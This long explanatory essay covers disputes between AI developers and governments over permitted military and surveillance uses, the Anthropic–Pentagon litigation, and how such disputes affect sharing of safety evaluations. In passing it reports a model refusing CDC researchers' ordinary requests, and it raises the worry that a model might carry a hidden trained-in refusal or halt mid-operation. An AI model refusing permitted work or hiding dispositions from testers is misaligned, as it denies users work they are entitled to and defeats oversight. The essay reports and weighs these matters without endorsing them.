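# Disagreements over permitted uses of AI and their effect on the sharing of safety evaluations

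## What is disputed, what is shared, and between whom

Companies that build large AI models set rules on what their customers may do with them. Governments that buy these models have their own needs, and can disagree sharply with the companies over weapons, surveillance and military operations. A *use dispute* is a disagreement among developers, among governments, or between the two over which uses of an AI system are lawful or acceptable. The best-known use dispute was between Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Pentagon in early 2026.

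These companies and governments also need information and access from one another to judge risk. A government cannot assess a model without access to it, and a developer may lack the classified knowledge about weapons that a good test requires. They therefore engage in *safety exchange*, which means sharing the results of *safety evaluations* (tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold), test methods, incident data and access to the models themselves. A use dispute may disrupt safety exchange between the same parties or leave it unaffected, and people who work on AI policy disagree about which outcome to expect and which to want.

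### Usage policies and the clause that displaces them

A *usage policy* is a developer's set of written rules for how customers may use its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, prohibits customers from using Claude to design weapons, write software for targeting or fire control, or track people without their consent. The ban on tracking explicitly covers "battlefield management" and predictive policing. Much of this is lawful when a state does it, as when armies design weapons or police watch suspects. Use disputes arise over lawful uses that a policy prohibits.

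Such a policy takes effect through contracts, trained refusals, filters and monitoring. The terms that Anthropic (2024) set for customers who use Claude through Google's cloud incorporate the policy by reference, allow Anthropic to update it, and require customers to make reasonable efforts to hold their own users to it. The developer also trains the model to decline certain requests. This behavior is stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), so it is present wherever the model runs. Filters, which engineers often call classifiers, are separate programs that check requests or answers and block some of them. Whoever operates the system can change or remove a filter without changing the model. Anthropic's staff also monitor for signs of violations and may warn a customer or slow, suspend or end its access. How much they can see varies. Under the 2024 cloud terms, the usage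 data that Anthropic received included measures such as volume but excluded the customer's content, so staff could detect a surge in use but could tell little about its purpose.

The contractual and technical layers differ most in timing. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, an account of the Pentagon's AI deals, procurement-law scholar Tillipman (2026) points out that a federal contractor in a dispute must typically keep performing the contract and seek relief afterwards, usually in money. A filter can stop the contested use as it happens, but only while the developer controls the filter, and that control weakens once the model runs inside a government system or another company's platform.

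Developers also make exceptions to their own rules. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows contracts that tailor the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers. For example, Anthropic may let selected agencies use its models for foreign intelligence analysis. The bans on weapons design and domestic surveillance stay in place. Anthropic itself judges each agency on criteria that include the agency's legal authorities, its willingness to keep talking with the company, and the degree of independent and democratic oversight it works under.

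An *any-lawful-use clause* is a contract term that lets a government customer use a model for every purpose the law allows, whatever the developer's usage policy says. The scholar Jessica Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that when a US agency buys AI as ordinary commercial software, the starting point is the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy. The agency can ask for wider rights, but the vendor has to agree. The Pentagon has also bought AI through "other transactions", flexible agreements outside the main federal procurement rules, where the terms are whatever the two sides negotiate.

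In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the head of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Department of War, 2026). He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman interprets those words as covering filters and refusals as well as contract terms. That interpretation is reasonable, though the memorandum does not mention filters.

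A civilian draft shows the mechanics in more detail. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for much of the US government, proposed a clause in March 2026 under the title GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It had three working parts:

- in any conflict with the vendor's own policies or terms, the clause would prevail;
- the government would receive an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose";
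- the system could not refuse a request on the strength of the vendor's "discretionary policies", although the vendor would not have to retrain the model or alter its weights.

As written, the third part would have eliminated policy-based filters. It would also in effect have forbidden trained refusals, but without requiring anyone to remove them. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, a law-firm analysis by Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), reports that GSA's revised proposal of 17 June dropped both the any-lawful-purpose licence and the rule against refusals, and limited the government to the purposes named in each contract.

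A developer can accept an "all lawful purposes" clause and still keep its own filters. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a contract that allows "all lawful purposes" while OpenAI runs the models on its own cloud and keeps full discretion over its safeguards. This is OpenAI's account, and the full contract is not public. Tillipman finds the central point unsettled, because nobody outside the agreement knows which provision takes precedence if a filter blocks a lawful use.

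### What safety exchange consists of

The things that parties exchange can be ranked roughly by how much they reveal. Each has some value to the recipient beyond judging risk, and a dispute over permitted uses puts that extra value in doubt.

Published results are the lowest level of sharing. They show readers how a model scored on the tests that the tester chose to report. A rival can use the scores in its marketing, and a government can use them in industrial policy. The US government's testing centre, for instance, assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the state of international competition among the subjects the centre evaluates. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Testers don't need the developer's consent to evaluate such a model,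 so a dispute with the developer cannot prevent the evaluation.

Private results include details that testers leave out of the public version, such as which safeguard failed and what input defeated it. Anyone who has these details can use them to attack the system until the developer fixes the flaw. A rival developer would also learn how far ahead or behind it is, and a defence ministry would learn which capabilities to ask for in its next contract.

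A recipient who has the test methods (the questions, the scoring rules and the software that runs them) can repeat an evaluation and decide whether to believe it, but can also train a model to pass. In chemistry or biology, good questions also give clues about which steps towards a weapon experts consider hard. Governments guard their methods for such reasons. Under GSA's March draft, agencies could run their own benchmarks on a vendor's deployed system at any time, would own those benchmarks, and had no duty to disclose them. The vendor would see the results only if the government chose to share them. According to Pullin and colleagues, the June version requires the government to reveal its methods only when it cites biased AI as grounds for action against the contractor.

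An *incident report* is an account of harm, a near miss or unauthorised behaviour by an AI system, passed to another developer, a government or the public. The recipient learns how a model failed in real conditions, which no test fully reproduces. The report may also expose the developer to lawsuits, identify the customer and, if the customer is an army, reveal a military operation. Both GSA drafts would require contractors to report an incident within 72 hours and send daily updates until they resolve it. The drafts take their definition of an incident from federal information-security law, so it fits a data breach better than a model that misbehaves. NIST has announced key practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of models.

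*Pre-release access* lets an outside tester use a model before the public can. The tester can ask its own questions instead of relying on what the developer chooses to report, while the answers might still change the release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* describes the US centre's agreements with developers as covering evaluation both before and after release. A government with early access also learns what its adversaries will soon be able to buy, and if it has a cyber force, it gets some weeks of exclusive use of a tool that may be good at finding software flaws.

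A *reduced-safeguard model* is a version with some refusals or filters removed so that testers can measure the underlying capabilities. Testers want it because they can't learn from a blocked answer what the model would have produced for someone who got around the safeguards. Sharing such a model gives the recipient a working tool rather than just a description of one, and the same qualities that make it useful for testing make it attractive for operations. OpenAI stresses that it does not supply the Pentagon with "guardrails off" models, and claims that other developers have reduced or removed their guardrails for national security customers. If that claim is correct, a tester and a military user may want much the same model, and only a *purpose limitation*, a rule that access given for testing may be used only for testing, separates the two uses.

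The order is not strict. A report of a battlefield failure could reveal more than pre-release access to a modest model for a week.

### The parties and their relations

The US testing body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reported. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", with the same legal meaning for now. The centre's published tasks have barely changed since June 2025. It makes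 voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons, and coordinates with other parts of the government, including the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often before release. NIST records a joint pre-deployment exercise by the two bodies when both still had "safety" in their names. Government testing institutes also have an international network. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists the network's founders as the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the European Union's AI Office. China was not among them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry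 body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to work together on safety practices.

Sharing of safety evaluations between a developer and a government is the most vulnerable to disputes over permitted uses, because the government both evaluates the developer's models and buys them. Different departments usually do these two jobs, but CAISI has a duty to coordinate with the Defense Department, so a developer cannot simply assume that the two are kept separate. Evaluations shared between two governments mostly concern models that neither of them built, so the developer's consent matters, as does what the receiving government's military might do with the information. Developers who share evaluations with each other are already commercial rivals, and one may have accepted military terms that the other refused.

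### Five effects, and how to tell a cause

A dispute over permitted uses may leave the exchange of safety information unaffected, or it may stop it entirely, even if nobody intends that. GSA's clause put benchmark testing, incident reporting and a seven-day notice of weakened safeguards in the same document as the licence terms, so a company that withdrew over the licence terms would also have lost those channels. A dispute may instead delay the exchange, which for pre-release access can amount to a loss, because results that arrive after release can no longer inform the decision to release. It may also narrow what is shared, as when a developer continues to share results but withholds methods, or gives testers the model with every filter on. Finally, it may redirect information to another body, such as from one country's institute to another's, which may change who receives the information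 without reducing how much is shared.

The fifth effect is that people become more cautious and volunteer less information, even though formal agreements stay in force. It leaves the least evidence of the five. Tillipman makes a related argument about contracts, that companies that have seen the government punish a hard negotiator will accept whatever terms it demands. That incentive is plausible, but showing that engineers have stopped answering testers' questions would require separate evidence.

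Disputes might even increase the sharing of safety evaluations. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that testing agreements with the government serve as "political insurance" for businesses choosing an AI supplier. If buyers agree, developers have a reason to sign up for more testing in a hostile political climate. This is one analyst's opinion, but it is a reason not to assume the direction of the effect.

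To attribute a change in sharing to a dispute over permitted uses, one has to establish what changed, when, what reasons the parties gave, and what else could explain it. Establishing what changed is difficult because much sharing is private, and there may be no record of how much took place before. The stated reasons come mostly from interested parties, some of them in litigation, so they are evidence of what a party wanted others to believe as well as of why it acted.

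The US centre dropped the word "safety" from its name in June 2025, seven months before the Pentagon's memorandum. The change of administration explains the renaming well enough without the quarrel over military use, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified it with complaints about censorship and regulation. The dispute's role in a later plan is less clear. In October 2026, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. The timing would fit an effect of the dispute, but a White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason, and without other evidence, the timing doesn't establish that the dispute caused the move.

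## Who decides which uses are allowed

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, called the company's worries about both uses "understandable" when he met its leaders in February 2026, but he would not accept that a supplier could forbid a use that the law allows.

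### From contract talks to the courts

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, adopted Claude Gov (a set of models for national security users) in March 2025, and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million that July. The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had not treated those limits as a security risk.

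In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a wider deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing any lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. After Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026, an exception for Anthropic would have gone against a standing order.

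Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and every other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to iTnews' *AI contract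 restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*.

A *supply chain risk designation* is a formal finding that lets a department exclude a supplier's products from its contracts on security grounds. Hegseth made the finding on 3 March under two statutes: section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers the military's national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which executive agencies in general can use. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation before Lin in California and the FASCSA designation before the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive one of the March documents, the determination itself, until 19 March.

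The first rulings in the two cases differed. On 26 March, Lin provisionally blocked the section 3252 designation and the president's order, and GSA then put Claude back on its purchasing lists (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In June, while both cases were pending, the Commerce Department also placed export controls on two newer Anthropic models for 18 days.

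On 27 August Lin struck down the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic. On 25 September a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). As of mid-November, the court had not ruled on the request.

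For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. The exclusion's reach beyond that is uncertain. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department has still not posted the formal exclusion order needed to apply it broadly. The law firm adds that the department has also suggested banning some systems even where contractors use them for other work, which may exceed its powers.

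### Why the two courts disagreed

The answer depends partly on how the statutes are worded. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, and saw nothing covert in a company openly stating its terms and arguing for them. FASCSA applies to "any person" and adds the words "otherwise manipulate" to sabotage. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He read the law as covering what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of motive. He had no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

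Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had foreign saboteurs in mind, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her account of a contractor's position after the ruling: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Her worry follows from the majority's broad reading of the statute, under which every developer manipulates its product, because every developer trains its models to refuse something. Only the Secretary's judgement of the risk then determines which developers he may exclude.

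The majority said that its ruling and Lin's could coexist. They can on the meaning of the statutes, but they are harder to reconcile on why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for speaking. She relied on the announcements of 27 February, in which Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric, and on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March to justify the designation. Michael gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Lin also noted that the department's record contained no supply chain concern about Anthropic from before the announcements, and that officials had prepared the supporting documents within days of being told the result.

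The D.C. Circuit found no connection between the speech and the exclusion. According to Steptoe, the majority treated the matter as a contract dispute in which Anthropic refused a term that the department considered essential, and a department may exclude a supplier for that. The timing gives this view some support, since Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and the trouble came only when he turned down the clause. But the refusal explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude much better than it explains an order to every military supplier to stop dealing with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded to Lin that this order had no statutory basis. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion, and it asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, reading ambiguities in the law in the government's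 favour.

The courts also disagreed on procedure. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a hearing before the government acted. The D.C. Circuit considered prompt notice and a chance to contest the exclusion afterwards to be enough.

The courts decided what the government may do to a company that refuses, but not who ought to set the limits. Lin accepted that the department is free to choose its AI suppliers, and the D.C. Circuit did not hold that a supplier does wrong by having terms. Whether the company should have had the choice at all depends on democratic authority, military practice and how AI models behave.

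### The case for the government

Elected officials, not companies, are accountable for how a country fights and whom it watches. Congress writes the laws on surveillance and the use of force, the president commands the armed forces, and courts and voters can check both. A supplier that adds its own prohibitions makes policy for the whole military without going through any of them. Michael said at a Washington conference in March that the Pentagon would not let one company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", iTnews reported. He later compared Claude to an aircraft, saying that Boeing and Lockheed do not tell the Pentagon where it may fly the planes it buys (NDTV Profit, *'Can't Use AI To Defend From Missile Attack'*).

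In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects that a supplier whose product the military depends on creates "operational uncertainty" if it keeps control over lawful uses. On this version of the argument, a company may refuse to supply the military, but once it becomes a supplier, it cannot keep a say in which lawful uses are allowed.

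The practical worry is that a restriction may interrupt a military operation. Michael told the March conference that he had reviewed AI contracts signed under the Biden administration and found dozens of restrictions, including one against planning any operation that might lead to "kinetics", meaning explosions. These terms applied to commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America. If an operator broke them, he said, the model could in theory stop partway through an operation. He did not name the supplier, but Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems at the time.

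Michael's best example is missile defence. A Chinese hypersonic missile might leave two minutes for an interception from space, too little for a person to steer the defence by hand. Michael says Anthropic told the Pentagon to call when it happened. In a court declaration, he gave a similar account of a meeting on 4 December 2025, where Anthropic's leaders supposedly said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. If that was the offer, it was a poor one, because nobody can negotiate an exception in two minutes and officers cannot plan around a defence that might not be available.

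Much of this depends on the word of Michael, who was both the Pentagon's negotiator and the official who assessed the risk. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage restrictions. Many of the terms that alarmed Michael must also have been among those that Anthropic had agreed to drop. The missile example is stronger than the rest because a defence that fires without a human decision could plausibly fall under the limit on autonomous weapons, which Anthropic kept.

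The government's third argument is technical, and it was the most important one in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic trains Claude's refusals, so it can train Claude to refuse a use it objects to as well as prohibit that use by contract. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". He could point to two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether the terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas, which press reports identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January.

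Both incidents are less damaging than they sound. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency and other suppliers to fix the problem. Accounts of the operation conflict. According to Steptoe's summary of the appeals ruling, Anthropic asserted that a potential operation would break its terms. According to Lin, an unnamed Anthropic executive asked another vendor about the operation, the company took no action, and Amodei assured the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection. Michael himself described the use as "clearly permitted" under the existing terms, so it is a poor example of a contract restricting the military.

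The technical argument also changed during the litigation. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. By then Anthropic had submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a model running on the Pentagon's systems stays as it is. Anthropic cannot see what users ask the model, change the model or switch it off. Each new version is a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before approving it for operations.

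The remaining possibility, that Anthropic trains a refusal into a future model and the tests miss it, is a serious technical concern. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's dispositions from its weights, and tests cover only some of the situations that a war might produce, so a refusal that appears only in rare conditions could go unnoticed. But Lin pointed out that the same is true of every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box". Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic was less trustworthy because, of all the suppliers, it was the one that had said openly which lawful uses it would refuse. Those stated refusals are a fair reason to prefer another supplier for a weapon system, but a weak reason to expect sabotage, since a company planning to subvert a model in secret would be unlikely to publish its objections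 first.

The Pentagon's own conduct is the strongest objection to this case. Hegseth kept Claude in service for up to six months after calling it a danger. Days before, he had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it, which would have meant using models that the government was forcing the company to train. On 4 March, the morning after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". By April, White House officials were discussing joint work on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cyber capabilities, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it. Lin concluded that officials who truly feared sabotage would not have acted this way.

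The government can partly justify using Claude for six more months. A customer can depend on a supplier it does not trust, and Geo News' *Pentagon strikes AI deals with 7 tech giants* (2026) reports that Pentagon staff were reluctant to give Claude up because they thought it better than the alternatives. If the government fears only that Claude may refuse a task, a gradual withdrawal makes sense, because planners can keep the model on office work and intelligence summaries and away from anything where a refusal would cost lives. That fear is enough to support the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. But Hegseth also found an "urgent national security interest" that required immediate action, and the six months of continued use are hard to reconcile with that finding.

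### The case for the developer

Anthropic's first argument is that its models are not good enough for some military uses. Language models sometimes act against the intentions of the people who trained them, which is more dangerous when they have little supervision. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", and that he was not second-guessing how the military conducts operations. A developer has watched its model fail in thousands of tests, so it knows things about the model that a customer does not. Harris and Cho report that the company believes putting current models in fully autonomous weapons would endanger American soldiers as well as civilians.

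This is an engineering claim that the Pentagon could in principle check. Lin recorded it as Anthropic's belief and made no finding of her own on how often Claude would pick the wrong target. Harris and Cho cite a related result on safeguards from UK AISI, which reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. That result suggests that an enemy might be able to turn a model against its user, but it gives no error rate for a model working normally.

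Michael's comparison with aircraft supports Anthropic's position here more than his own. Boeing does not choose where its aircraft fly, but aircraft makers do state the speed and load beyond which a wing may fail, and no air force treats that as interference. An air force can still decide to exceed those limits, however, while the prohibition Anthropic wanted would take that decision away. The engineering argument justifies a warning and a refusal to vouch for the product. Justifying a ban also requires a moral argument, that the people who would suffer from a mistake are not the ones taking the risk. The case for a ban could also lapse, because a later model might be reliable enough.

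The argument about surveillance does not expire in this way. Anthropic held that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Much of people's protection from their governments came from the amount of work surveillance required. An agency might lawfully hold millions of records, but its analysts could read only a few of them. A model can read them all and assemble a profile of each person without breaking the law at any step. A clause that permits all lawful uses therefore permits this profiling, even though legislators might well have banned it had they foreseen it. Anthropic also raised a concern about reliability, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user had intended.

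Even if the law has fallen behind, one can argue that Congress should fix it and that a company that fills the gap is legislating, however well it does so. Anthropic's best reply is that it was trying to bind only its own customers. It asked only to be free not to sell its product for two purposes until the law caught up.

The government's freedom to buy elsewhere is the strongest part of the developer's case. Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit in May that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly holding to its terms. She also held that a company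 may explain those terms in public, because the proper limits on government use of AI are a public concern even when they come up in a contract negotiation. If the government can punish a company for explaining its terms, other suppliers will not voice their doubts. Trade associations told the court that their members already feared similar treatment.

Some unexpected groups supported this position. The D.C. Circuit lists briefs on Anthropic's side from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, from 149 former judges, and from employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Only Thayer filed one for the government. Judges do not decide cases by counting briefs, and an officer may oppose the designation while disliking Anthropic's terms. But the list does show that not everyone with experience of command reaches Michael's conclusion.

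The obvious objection to Anthropic deciding which uses are allowed is that nobody elected it. Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The company alone writes its usage policy and decides on exceptions, and citizens who think a limit is too strict or too loose cannot vote on it.

How much weight this deserves depends on whether the customer can go elsewhere, because a supplier that the Pentagon can replace within months has little power over military decisions. While Claude was the only model on classified systems, a refusal by Anthropic came close to a veto, at least for the months needed to bring in a replacement. But by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight companies on classified systems, including Google and xAI, according to Harris and Cho; Geo News counted seven. Vincent (2026) reports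 in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on 31 August on GenAI.mil, the portal where the dispute had begun.

The same facts also weaken Anthropic's position. If a competitor's model will do the work, the refusal keeps Anthropic from taking part in work it objects to and may protect its reputation, but it doesn't prevent surveillance of Americans. It might delay the surveillance or make it less effective if Claude is the better model. A usage policy is at best a stopgap because it lasts only as long as the company is willing and able to keep it, so people who want lasting protection from AI surveillance need a statute.

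Under an any-lawful-use clause, the department's own lawyers in practice decide first whether a use is lawful, often in secret, and many such uses will never come before a judge. The clause therefore does not give the public the decision. The government still has a better claim to accountability than Anthropic, because Congress can demand answers and change the law. But that claim is weaker than the appeal to elected authority suggests, and it is weakest for classified surveillance, where Anthropic had set one of its two restrictions.

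The two arguments overlap more than the public quarrel suggested. Dunbar said that the government could stop buying, and Thayer said that a company could decline to sell. They disagree about what should happen when a supplier's model is already inside military systems, perhaps through a contractor, and the customer wants a use that the terms do not cover. The government's operational argument is strongest here, and the right to walk away is worth less to both sides because neither can do so quickly. A sensible contract would settle in advance what happens in that situation, including how long the supplier must keep the service running and who bears the risk of the disputed use. Amodei's offers of an orderly transition were a step toward such a contract, unlike a telephone call during a missile attack.

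### Accepting the clause and keeping some control

Other developers agreed to all lawful uses but sought protection through narrower contract terms or technical safeguards. OpenAI's agreement is the best known because the company has described it publicly. iTnews reported that a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested the Pentagon had accepted restrictions much like those it had just refused Anthropic.

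OpenAI's published wording is more modest than that. It rules out using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Language it announced a few days later rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with existing law. Both provisions depend on rules that already bind the Pentagon. They may still be useful, because a breach of the law would also be a breach of contract, and OpenAI could object without suing over the underlying rule. But if the department relaxes its policy on human control, the first restriction would seem to narrow too. And if surveillance law has gaps, as Amodei believes, a clause that refers to that law will have the same gaps.

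Amodei was blunter in an internal memorandum that The Information published in March. He called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He was writing about a rival on the day he lost the customer, so his tone proves little. Whether his criticism is right depends on the contract terms.

If OpenAI's filters work on its own cloud as the company describes, the technical half of the arrangement deserves more credit than he gave it. Anthropic had nothing comparable on Claude Gov, where Lin found that the limits were purely contractual. A monitoring tool gave risk scores to users' requests, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not intervene. OpenAI may therefore have more power to block a lawful use than Anthropic did, even though OpenAI агreed to accept all of them and Anthropic refused. If Michael is worried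 that a model will stop in the middle of an operation, a filter on the supplier's own cloud ought to trouble him more than a clause that Anthropic had no means of enforcing.

Michael does not appear to see it that way, since he has named OpenAI, Google and SpaceX as companies willing to work under the department's standard requirements. The Pentagon may care most about the principle that the government decides, and accept filters as long as the supplier concedes that principle in writing. Or it may expect the clause to prevail whenever the filters conflict with it. Both explanations fit the public evidence, but they have very different consequences for anyone relying on the filters. OpenAI's legal position is also less secure than it may look. If training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation under FASCSA, then running a filter that blocks them probably does too, and OpenAI is protected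 mainly by the Pentagon's satisfaction with it.

### A limit on a foreign military

Microsoft faced a similar choice in 2025 with a foreign government customer. In August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft ordered a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, citing its rule against mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel, including on cybersecurity.

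Smith also said that the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. Those records can show how much storage a customer uses and where, but not what it stores, so that information had to come from journalists. A provider that relies on the press to detect violations of its usage policy will find few of them, and even fewer in classified systems.

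The objection about accountability applies here as well, since Microsoft, an American company, overrode Israel's elected government on a matter of intelligence. But the Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank whose calls the unit recorded do not vote in Israeli elections, so the argument that the public can correct its own government does not apply to them. When the people affected by a use have no say over the government that orders it, a company's limit may be one of the few checks available, though these Palestinians have no say over Microsoft either.

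The case is a clearer warning for the Pentagon, because a supplier cut off services to a military customer over how the customer used them. The supplier could do this because it ran the cloud. OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon gives OpenAI the same kind of control, which Anthropic never had over the models it delivered to classified systems.

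## Whether safety testing can be kept apart from disputes over use

A government that rejects a developer's limits on using its model for surveillance may still want to know whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, and the developer may want the government's biologists to test for this. *Separation* means that the two keep sharing safety evaluations even when they disagree about uses. *Linkage* means making that sharing depend on agreement about uses, or using either one as leverage to win concessions on the other. Which policy is better depends heavily on what the testers measure and what they hand over.

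### The case for separation

The argument for keeping safety testing apart from disputes over use depends on two claims. The first is that some risks from AI fall on everybody, including people who had no part in building or using the system. The second is that knowing about those risks helps each party protect itself without giving the others much of an advantage. If both are true, each party gains by sharing what it knows, even with a party whose uses of AI it condemns.

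In April 2025 more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore and set out most of this reasoning in *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities for AI safety. They used the term "areas of mutual interest" for research and information that developers would gain from sharing widely, even with competitors. They compared AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for the same airlines but collaborate on safety information and standards. In one of their examples, a company or country that discovers that a new system could help criminals around the world may want to warn the others so that they can prepare. At a second meeting in May 2026, the participants kept the argument but made an exception for sensitive intellectual property. They added that a few prominent incidents anywhere can create enough unease to deny everyone the benefits of a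 technology.

The claim about shared risk is convincing for pathogens, criminal hacking and AI systems that escape their operators' control. A pandemic would spread regardless of whose model helped start it. It is less convincing for a weakness in one army's targeting software, which endangers that army and the civilians near its targets but may benefit its enemy.

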